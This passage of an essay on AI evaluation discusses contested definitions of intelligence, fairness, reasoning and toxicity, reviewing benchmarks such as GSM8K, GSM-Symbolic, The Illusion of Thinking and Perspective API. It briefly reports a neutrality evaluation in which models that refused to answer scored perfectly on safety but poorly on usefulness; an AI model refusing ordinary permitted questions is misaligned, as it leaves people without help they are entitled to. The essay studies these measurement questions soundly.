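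General intelligence meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Aguilera Briones considers it appraisive, complex and open, and thinks the rival parties know it is contested, but leaves undecided whether they share an exemplar. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, regards a shared exemplar as the key to Gallie's theory, although other interpreters give it less weight. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate for the exemplar. Most of the definitions compare machines with people, but they differ over which people and which abilities matter.

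Medicine offers a clearer case of a shared exemplar. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describe an older view of medical professionalism that stresses detachment and self-regulation, and a newer one that stresses collaboration and accountability to society. Supporters of both views claim the physician William Osler as a forerunner. Bowker and Atkinson argue that further literature reviews cannot settle which view is right, because the two sides disagree about what doctors owe society.

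### Fairness and privacy

Researchers who study algorithms encountered competing definitions of fairness in a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. An investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the software was fair because Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

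Both descriptions can be accurate. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, quote a formula by Alexandra Chouldechova that connects the quantities involved:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates high risk. If two groups both have a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent, but half of the first group reoffends and 30 percent of the second does, FPR is 40 percent in the first group and about 17 percent in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system cannot equalise all three measures.

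Jacobs and Wallach conclude that Northpointe and its critics held different views of what fairness requires. Northpointe wanted a rating to mean the same thing for everyone, whereas its critics wanted both groups to suffer comparable errors. Choosing between these views is a value judgment, and Jacobs and Wallach object that expressing it mathematically hides it from the defendants it affects. They require researchers to state which definition of fairness they are using, but do not insist on a single definition before anyone measures it.

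Jacobs and Wallach describe a contested concept as one with several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting meanings. This description combines context-dependence and conflict, which are worth separating. Fairness may properly require different things in a courtroom and in a lottery, whereas the COMPAS definitions of fairness are conflicting standards for the same decisions about the same defendants.

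Some of the confusion also came from ordinary ambiguity in the word "fairness". Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, point out that lawyers apply the word both to procedures and to the allocation of resources or punishments, while quantitative researchers often treat fairness as a mathematical problem of allocation. They attribute part of the COMPAS dispute to people not making clear how they were assessing fairness. They developed a set of dimensions along which people from different disciplines can compare their definitions, rather than proposing a single one.

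It is less clear whether privacy is contested in Gallie's sense. Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016), in *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, argue that it is, and that this allows the concept to adapt to new technology. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, disagrees and proposes a useful test, which is to look at what people argue about. People agree that justice is good and argue about whether a particular arrangement is just. He thinks they mostly agree about whether someone has privacy and argue about whether it is desirable. Suppose a country publishes tax returns, but a few well-connected people keep theirs secret. The government could fix this with less privacy, by publishing everyone's returns, or with more, by publishing none, but nobody would try to correct an injustice by treating everyone unjustly.

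O'Hara's test also works for general intelligence. When researchers said in 2023 that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, the dispute that followed, as Aguilera Briones describes it, was mostly about whether the model's behaviour counted as general intelligence. People largely agreed on what the model had done. O'Hara expects this pattern with a contested concept, though people also disagree about whether building AGI would be good.

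### The argument from contestedness

These cases support a more general argument about benchmarks:

1. Competent users apply the word differently.
2. The word appraises as well as describes.
3. Every measurement presupposes some definition, so no score can decide between definitions.
4. Therefore a benchmark's author makes a choice that needs a justification beyond the data.

The verdicts on AGI show that competent people can apply a word very differently, and Bean and colleagues' reviewers judged nearly half the definitions in their benchmark papers to be contested. People have a reason to insist on one definition when applying the word also means crediting an achievement. If the word only classified facts, Gallie observed, it would usually be absurd to insist on one of several equally good classifications. To call a machine "intelligent" is to credit an achievement, even for people who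 would prefer that nobody build one. The argument has less force for a narrow label such as "exact copying of a string", which carries little praise.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who measures an abstract concept has to choose which of its meanings the results will reflect. For example, a low score on ARC-AGI is evidence that a model learns new skills inefficiently, but it is evidence of low intelligence only for someone who already accepts that intelligence includes learning efficiency. Using the score to defend that definition would therefore be circular.

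This conclusion does not make all definitions equally good. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, ask researchers to state their constructs clearly and show that they are appropriate and well justified. Gallie thought that arguments about contested concepts could be rational without ending in agreement. In his example of a championship, an impressive performance by one team may convert a wavering supporter of another and give committed supporters something to think about. Similarly, a model that passes difficult exams but cannot learn a simple new game gives people who define intelligence by performance a reason to reconsider their definition, though it does not refute it.

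The argument also doesn't depend on all of Gallie's theory. It holds if a definition is in dispute when someone builds the benchmark, even if the dispute is later settled.

### Giving each sense its own label

These disputes may be only about words. Chalmers suggests checking this by setting aside the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. If they have defined the word differently, each definition can have its own label. For example, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices.

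In disputes about AGI, we could call good performance on many tasks "intelligence₁" and efficient learning "intelligence₂". Many people would then agree that a particular model has a lot of the first and little of the second. Benchmark authors should try giving each meaning its own term early, because it takes little effort and may resolve the dispute. Chalmers suggests that the argument over whether Pluto is a planet may be largely about how to use the word "planet". If a dispute about a capability is also about how to use a word, a benchmark author can pick a definition and state it.

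The method does not resolve every dispute, as Chalmers acknowledges. People may agree on who has freedom₁ and freedom₂ but disagree about which of them moral responsibility requires. They may also disagree about which kind of intelligence a buyer or regulator should care about. Chalmers accepts that words matter when they have legal force or strong associations, as "murder" and "torture" do. "AGI" has acquired some of this force, since company valuations, regulation and contractual rights can depend on whether AGI has arrived. Separate labels make the remaining disagreement clearer, but when a contract uses "AGI" without a subscript, someone must still decide which definition applies.

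### Improving a definition by measuring

Scientists built thermometers before they had a perfect definition of temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they started from sensations of hot and cold, built crude instruments, and used the results to improve both the instruments and the concept. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another and favoured air thermometers because they agreed more consistently than mercury ones. Researchers might likewise start with a rough test of intelligence and use the results to refine the definition. Wallach and colleagues expect some of this, since researchers often revise their definition when they run into practical problems building a measuring instrument.

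Regnault's comparison helped because people could agree that a good type of thermometer should give consistent readings. Gallie similarly argued that scientists can decisively reject a hypothesis because they share methods for choosing between rival hypotheses, but that the users of a contested concept have no such methods. For example, someone who defines intelligence by performance and someone who defines it by learning would disagree about which changes had improved a test.

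Measurement results can still count against a definition, for instance by showing that abilities it treats as one vary independently. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that measurement has no bearing on definitions. Gallie allowed that experience might make one description of an achievement generally more acceptable if the achievement were not open to unpredictable change. Gradual refinement therefore seems promising where people already agree on what success looks like. Where they disagree, it mostly improves each rival definition by that definition's own standards.

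### Measuring every definition at once

Dai and Xiao propose keeping all the rival metrics, even when no model can satisfy them all. They argue that each metric may represent some group's values, so dropping one leaves that group out. Each may also cover only part of a complex concept, as tests of general, emotional and practical intelligence cover different parts of what people mean by "intelligence". They add that training a model on conflicting objectives can stop it from exploiting the weaknesses of a single metric. That may be a good reason to train models this way, but it does not show that the metrics measure the right thing.

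Separate scores reveal trade-offs that a single score hides. Dai and Xiao cite an evaluation of political neutrality that covered nine language models and 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer earned a perfect safety score but scored poorly on usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views kept fairness high but risked giving readers too much information. The conflicts can also be milder in practice than in theory. Bell and colleagues studied 18 real-world datasets and, by allowing small differences between groups, found many models that came close to satisfying incompatible definitions of fairness. In such cases, it may be unnecessary to choose one definition over another.

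Evaluators can rarely measure a capability under every definition of it. An old survey lists more than 70 definitions of intelligence, so someone has to decide which ones to test. Combining the scores requires choosing weights, and if the scores stay separate, the people who use them have to weigh them. Calling a difference between groups "small" also requires a judgement about how much unfairness is tolerable.

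Medical schools face this problem whenever they assess competence. Bowker and Atkinson recommend combining several kinds of assessment, stating the working definition of competence, and remaining willing to revise it. Examiners still have to pass or fail each trainee, and they have to defend their threshold as their own decision.

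## Reasoning

Researchers who test language models for reasoning use at least four definitions of it. If a model adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and correctly answers 5,050, it may count as reasoning under some of these definitions but not others.

- If reasoning means getting hard problems right, the answer counts however the model found it, provided the problem is hard enough.
- If it means taking valid steps, the working matters. The numbers form 50 pairs (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on) that each add up to 101, and a model that argues this way has reasoned. A model whose two mistakes happened to cancel out has not.
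- If it means generalising to changed or unfamiliar problems, the model should also be able to add up the numbers from 1 to 60. The sum from 1 to 100 is a famous puzzle, so the model may have recalled the answer.
- If it means an ability with a particular place among other abilities, one sum is hardly evidence at all. The model's scores on many reasoning tasks should go together, and they should relate to its memory and other abilities in the way a theory of reasoning predicts.

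### Four mathematics benchmarks

Wallach and colleagues point out that philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists dispute what reasoning is, and that education researchers have several accounts of mathematical reasoning. Mathematics benchmarks also start from different ideas of what to measure. MATH, a collection of competition problems, is about "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is about "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". GSM8K grew out of an interest in multi-step reasoning but scores only the final number. REASONEVAL scores the steps for accuracy and redundancy.

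The same solution can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another. A solution might reach the right number in twelve lines, of which one is false and three repeat earlier lines. GSM8K's scorer would give it full marks, while REASONEVAL's should flag four of the lines. FrontierMath's definition of reasoning is probably the hardest to test with set problems, since research also involves finding questions worth asking.

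Wallach and colleagues complain that the descriptions of these benchmarks rarely include an explicit definition. They often mix up the question of what to measure with practical matters such as where to get the problems. The scores also reflect things unrelated to mathematics. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models' results correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in their training data.

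Language models often reach right answers after making wrong steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. On tests that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from errors two to three times as often, though on some tests they also made more errors. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. When neither kind of model made a detectable error, both got 96 to 99 percent of the answers right.

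Someone who notices a mistake and corrects it still seems to be reasoning. Anyone who defines reasoning as requiring valid steps therefore has to specify whether this applies to the rough working or to the finished argument.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Psychologists rarely try to test reasoning directly, because a single test is likely to leave out important parts of it. Freiesleben wants benchmark designers to start from a network of related abilities. He takes his network for reasoning from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which many psychometricians regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities.

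The model has three levels. Narrow tasks are at the bottom, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, judging whether a syllogism is valid, or planning several moves ahead. Broad abilities are in the middle, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval. A general factor, *g*, is at the top and represents the tendency of people who do well in one area to do well in others. Psychologists still debate whether *g* is a real thing or a convenient summary of correlations.

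A designer who builds a reasoning benchmark from this model makes a separate benchmark for each narrow task. An item for sequence continuation might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct next number. Each benchmark needs its own evidence of validity. Someone choosing a language model to fill in tax forms, for example, should check that the scores predict success at that task.

The designer then takes a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score. In Freiesleben's example, this score should rise with scores for working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.

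The weights given to different tasks can change which model ranks as the better reasoner. For example, imaginary model A scores 90 on sequences, 60 on syllogisms and 30 on planning, while model B scores 60, 60 and 70. With equal weights, B is the better reasoner (63 against 60). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A is better (69 against 62). Weights estimated from people's test results would settle the ranking only if the three tasks contribute to reasoning in models as they do in people.

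The main objection to the proposal is that CHC describes people. Freiesleben uses it anyway to preserve the everyday meaning of "reasoning", but this can be awkward, as working memory shows. In people, working memory is so closely tied to reasoning that Kyllonen and Christal titled a 1990 paper *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* Yet some studies have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

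In the CHC model, such a result is a mismatch, which suggests that a test is bad or the theory is wrong. But people have to keep intermediate results in their heads, while a language model can write them down and read them back, so it may depend less on the kind of memory that the test measures. A designer could change the network to allow for this, but each change takes the word further from its human meaning, and keeping that meaning was the reason for starting with CHC. Designers also can't simply reuse human tests, because many of the questions may be in the models' training data.

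### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known criticisms of language models' mathematics, defines reasoning in terms of generalisation. It describes logical reasoning as the process by which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement is meant to exclude memorised solutions and the imitation of steps seen before.

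They took 100 questions from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template, replacing names and numbers with variables. The template for Beth's cookie problem, for instance, could produce a question about five batches of three dozen cookies shared equally among 12 people, which makes 15 each. They set conditions on the variables to ensure whole-number answers, and kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not get harder. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

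Scores varied between versions, with a gap between the highest and lowest of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's range on the new versions, as one would expect if the training data had included some of the originals. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers, and scores were lower on longer questions. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer caused the largest drops, of up to 65 percent.

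The variation between versions is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. A spread of 12 or 15 points therefore shows little more than that a model makes mistakes on questions it could have got right. The difference between original and new questions is better evidence because it mostly goes in one direction. But it was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b, so these two models generalised well on this measure.

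Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Their experiment does not directly test this conclusion, because they define reasoning as a process but measure accuracy, which depends only on the final answers. Whether a problem is new to a model also depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

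The irrelevant clause tests whether a model uses every number it finds. A model may learn to do this from school problems, which usually contain only the information needed to solve them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applies the same principle to questions that are worded like riddles but need no inventive reading. It borrows the idea from a test of models that process images. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. When a researcher showed the models similar pictures in which the lines really did differ in length, the models reported an illusion. Errors of this kind are good evidence that a model is responding to how a problem looks, but the model may still reason soundly on problems that are what they appear to be.

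The models tested in *GSM-Symbolic* are from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are out of date. Its method of making new versions of old questions is still useful to anyone who defines reasoning in terms of generalisation.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Several of the same researchers then turned to puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

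- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $N$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, in at least $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
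- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

A simulator checked every move, so the study tested both whether each step was valid and whether the models generalised to larger problems. It mainly compared two thinking models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-thinking counterparts. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

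On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models or better. On medium ones the thinking models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. The thinking models also began to write less as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far extra computation helps. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions a different interpretation, that the models somehow recognised that they could not finish. The models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

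Critics replied that the study had measured the wrong thing. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves, and a model that knows the method may still be unable to write them all out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models instead had to write a short program that prints the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out.

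Another criticism was that River Crossing has no solution under these rules when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main findings still held. Accuracy on River Crossing was already collapsing at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also still collapsed when the team removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

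These replies answer the simplest version of the criticism, that the models ran out of room. They are less effective against the objection that small errors accumulate over long answers. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, it will complete a 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73 percent of the time, an 8-disk puzzle 8 percent of the time and a 10-disk puzzle almost never. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. Removing the randomness doesn't rule this out, because a model can make mistakes without it.

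But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It almost always solved the 31-move version but could not solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. That would be a failure to generalise, regardless of the answer's length.

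The remaining disagreement is largely about how to define reasoning. Both sides accept that the models could not reliably write out long solutions, and that models can write a correct program. The *Comment* treats finding the method as the reasoning and writing out the moves as clerical work, whereas Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. A psychologist might say that a model that can write the program but makes a mistake at move 40 has the competence without the performance.

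*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a later run of the Tower of Hanoi with Qwen3-4B, a small model without thinking. With seven disks, it played correctly for 22 moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and finished at move 63 with all the disks supposedly on the right peg, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves. Results from a model this small, or from the early 2025 models in the original study, are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

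### Constructed languages

Behind many of these disputes is the more general claim that language models only repeat patterns of words. Bender and colleagues gave this claim its name in 2021 when they called such models "stochastic parrots". Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong version of it, that co-occurring words and other surface patterns explain everything a model does. They described made-up languages to the models without giving examples of the desired output. The languages' rules were so unusual that following them meant producing text unlike almost anything in the training data.

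In one experiment, the models wrote stories of about 20 sentences under three conditions. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second made the same request but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only echoed their prompts, the second and third conditions should have given similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in 50 stories per condition, after the researchers removed stray text.

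| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Just listing the pairs had a small effect, while telling the models to use them had a very large one. The exception was Llama, a base model without the usual training to follow instructions, which hardly used the rare pairs in any condition.

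Other rules required the models to add a second, marked verb next to each ordinary verb, or to translate into an invented language. All the models produced double verbs, and when they were told to make the second verb unrelated to the first, the pairs became less similar in meaning. Some models got the hardest translation task exactly right, even though the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages.

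Under the definition based on generalisation, this is evidence in the models' favour, since the goals were about as unfamiliar as a language task can be. But the standard was modest, because Zimmerman and colleagues looked only for movement in the predicted direction, and many outputs broke the rules. They state that they have not shown human-like understanding, much less reasoning.

The results contradict *GSM-Symbolic* less directly than they might seem to. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that models go beyond memorising words and can match abstract reasoning steps, but denied that this is formal reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, almost anything a model does is pattern matching. The term then no longer distinguishes the two positions, and both sides would do better to specify what kind of pattern would count as reasoning.

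### The invariant subspace problem

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One concerned operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays where it is, and every point on the plane through the equator stays on that plane. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every linear operator has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones, which are the zero point and the whole space. The problem was whether this is also true of bounded operators and closed subspaces in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which extends ordinary lengths and angles to infinitely many dimensions.

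It does not. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator without any such subspace. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

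This result is a clear success by the standard of correct answers to hard problems. The mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew it when a gap was found a few days later. The result also directly satisfies FrontierMath's idea of reasoning, because it is a contribution to research and not a test score used as a proxy for one.

The finished argument meets the standard of valid steps too. A checker does not confirm that the formal theorem is the one people wanted, so someone has to compare the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the Lean statement matches the Hilbert space problem, and that three separate checkers accepted the proof. These checks don't show how the model found the argument or how many false starts came first. If reasoning includes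 that search, the proof leaves out most of it, as do the proofs that people publish.

The definition based on novelty fits well, since the model could not have memorised an answer that nobody had. It did have help from a construction it read on 5 November, which came from a recent OpenAI result on a related but easier problem, but its own proof connects the building blocks of the operator differently. Mathematicians routinely build on related results in this way, so a definition of novelty that excluded such work would exclude most of mathematics.

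Another case shows that "novel" can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so only the formal proof was new. Whether Claude reached a "novel" goal depends on whether the goal was to prove the theorem or to write a formal proof of it.

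One proof leaves some questions about generalisation open. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds on problems of this kind, or whether an irrelevant clause in a school problem would mislead it. It also doesn't show how well the models Anthropic sells would do, because an internal research model found the proof.

The proof provides the least evidence about reasoning when reasoning is defined by its relations to other abilities. If a person had written the proof, we would expect that person to be good at logic puzzles and planning, because these abilities are correlated in people. We would need separate evidence to expect the same of a model. A CHC-style evaluation would require scores on many tasks from many models, and proving a single theorem, however difficult, would hardly change those scores.

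### A tutor and a solver

A school that wants a mathematics tutor needs a definition of reasoning based on valid steps, because its pupils will try to learn from the explanations. A correct answer with a false step in the middle may do more harm than an obvious mistake, because the pupil has no reason to doubt it. REASONEVAL's two measures suit this purpose quite well, since repetition also makes an explanation harder to follow. The school should add a test of generalisation in the style of *GSM-Symbolic*, because pupils will bring questions with their own numbers and sometimes with information they don't need. A model's proof of a new theorem in functional analysis would be little evidence that it can explain school mathematics in valid steps or handle these variations.

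Now consider a company that wants a solver to produce proofs in Lean. A machine checks every proof and rejects the bad ones, so faulty working costs the company time and computing power but does not mislead anyone. What matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

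$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and 50 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 92 percent. A solver that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts could be worth buying if attempts are cheap, even though a tutor that was right 5 percent of the time would be useless.

Counting several attempts can also change which model looks best. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did about as well as thinking models when both could use the same total number of tokens and one correct answer was enough. The thinking models still did better on newer competition problems. The company should compare models this way on problems like its own. It should also test whether the models translate its problems into Lean faithfully, because the checker will accept a valid proof even if the statement was mistranslated.

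The school and the company would even judge answers to the Tower of Hanoi differently. A short program that prints all 32,767 moves is ideal for the company, but a pupil learning to solve the puzzle by hand needs a tutor that can get past move 23.

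## Toxicity

"Toxicity" can refer to a model's propensity to produce toxic text, to its ability to detect such text, or to the text itself. A model may never write insults yet be bad at spotting them, or it may spot them well yet write them whenever a user asks. Researchers have to define toxic text first, because they need the definition to measure the propensity and the ability.

### Three definitions and four hard cases

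For most of the past decade, the usual definition of toxicity was the one behind Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that scores the toxicity of a short text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw had comment sections in mind, but researchers also used the tool for other purposes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

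Hate speech is a narrower concept than toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Protected groups are those defined by characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Calling artists parasites is not hate speech by this definition, because artists are not a protected group, though it may well drive artists out of a discussion.

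A third definition is based on harm to the reader. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* that a comment can hurt people without breaking any platform's rules.

Four hard cases show how far these definitions diverge:

| Text | Likely to make people leave? | Abuse of a protected group? | Harmful to the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
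| A gay man jokingly calls himself by a homophobic slur | Not among friends, perhaps among strangers | No | Depends on the reader |
| A news report quotes a politician's racist insult | Unlikely | The insult is, the report is not | Possibly, for people the insult targets |
| A courteous post argues that immigrants are less than human | Immigrants may leave, others may stay | Yes | Probably, for immigrants |
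| A villain in a novel makes racist threats | There is no discussion to leave | Not if the novel doesn't endorse them | Depends on the reader's age and experience |

The hate speech definition gives the firmest answers, but applying it requires knowing who is speaking and why. Older classifiers processed only the words. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Perspective correctly classified 28 percent of reclaimed slurs and 16 percent of statements that quote hate to denounce it. It caught 99 percent of explicitly dehumanising statements, but these were blunt, such as calling a group scum. Hartmann and colleagues cite later work in which it systematically missed hate that depends on background knowledge, which can include hate in polite posts. The AI Incident Database reproduces the conclusion of researchers who tried Perspective on American news and found it misleading, for instance where people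 expressed incivility through sarcasm.

Jigsaw's definition depends on a prediction about how readers will react, which may be false. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. On Twitter, toxic conversations also tended to attract more replies than others. The same comment may repel some people and draw others in, and the definition does not specify whose reaction counts.

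The people who labelled Perspective's training data also worked from a looser definition than the published one. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the conversation. Under the labelling instructions, either condition was enough. A rude joke that everyone enjoys is therefore toxic under the instructions but not the definition. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the service, used the looser version.

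Ordinary usage is broader still. In a pilot survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people how they decide whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive", and received 225 usable answers. About 60 percent of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, and a third mentioned hate speech or attacks on identity. Some also mentioned swearing, threats, or off-topic or unconstructive comments. Nobody asked about "hateful" mentioned off-topic comments.

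### What a model writes and what it recognises

Researchers usually measure a model's propensity for toxicity by collecting its outputs and counting how many a classifier flags. The result therefore depends on the classifier as well as the model. Jigsaw retrained its classifier, Perspective, from time to time without publishing version numbers. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing whether models continue a text with toxic language. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring the same model outputs also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity benchmark of HELM, an evaluation project.

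The language of a text also affected its score. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With such a classifier, a model that insulted people in Hindi would appear much less toxic than one that did so in English.

Filtering the training data can reduce toxic output but also damage a model's understanding. Perspective too often flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs as toxic, so developers who used it as a filter removed too much of this text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand the affected communities less well. Developers who then grade the models with Perspective will not notice the loss, because the same errors affect the grades.

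Researchers measure a model's ability to detect toxicity by comparing its classifications with human labels. The measurement is only as reliable as the labels, and people often disagree about them.

### How much raters disagree

Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and each received five ratings. All five ratings were the same for only 15 percent of comments. The sample overstates the disagreement in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose many comments with middling Perspective scores after a pilot showed that raters disagreed most about these.

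Some of the variation was associated with people's backgrounds and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds that an LGBTQ+ participant would rate a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those for other participants. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people who considered religion very important, compared with those who considered it unimportant. It was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content, but 0.78 for people who had seen others targeted, perhaps because they had become used to it. The share of comments a person flags changes proportionally less than the odds do. If someone flags 30 percent of comments, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises the share to 41 percent.

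Kumar and colleagues also set a separate Perspective threshold for each person to predict which comments that person would not want to see. Accuracy rose from 0.37 with one threshold for everybody to an average of 0.68. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, and the best, for age groups, reached 0.44. With 20 comments per person, some of the individual improvement is probably overfitting. Still, the gap between individual and group thresholds suggests that people within each group differ a great deal.

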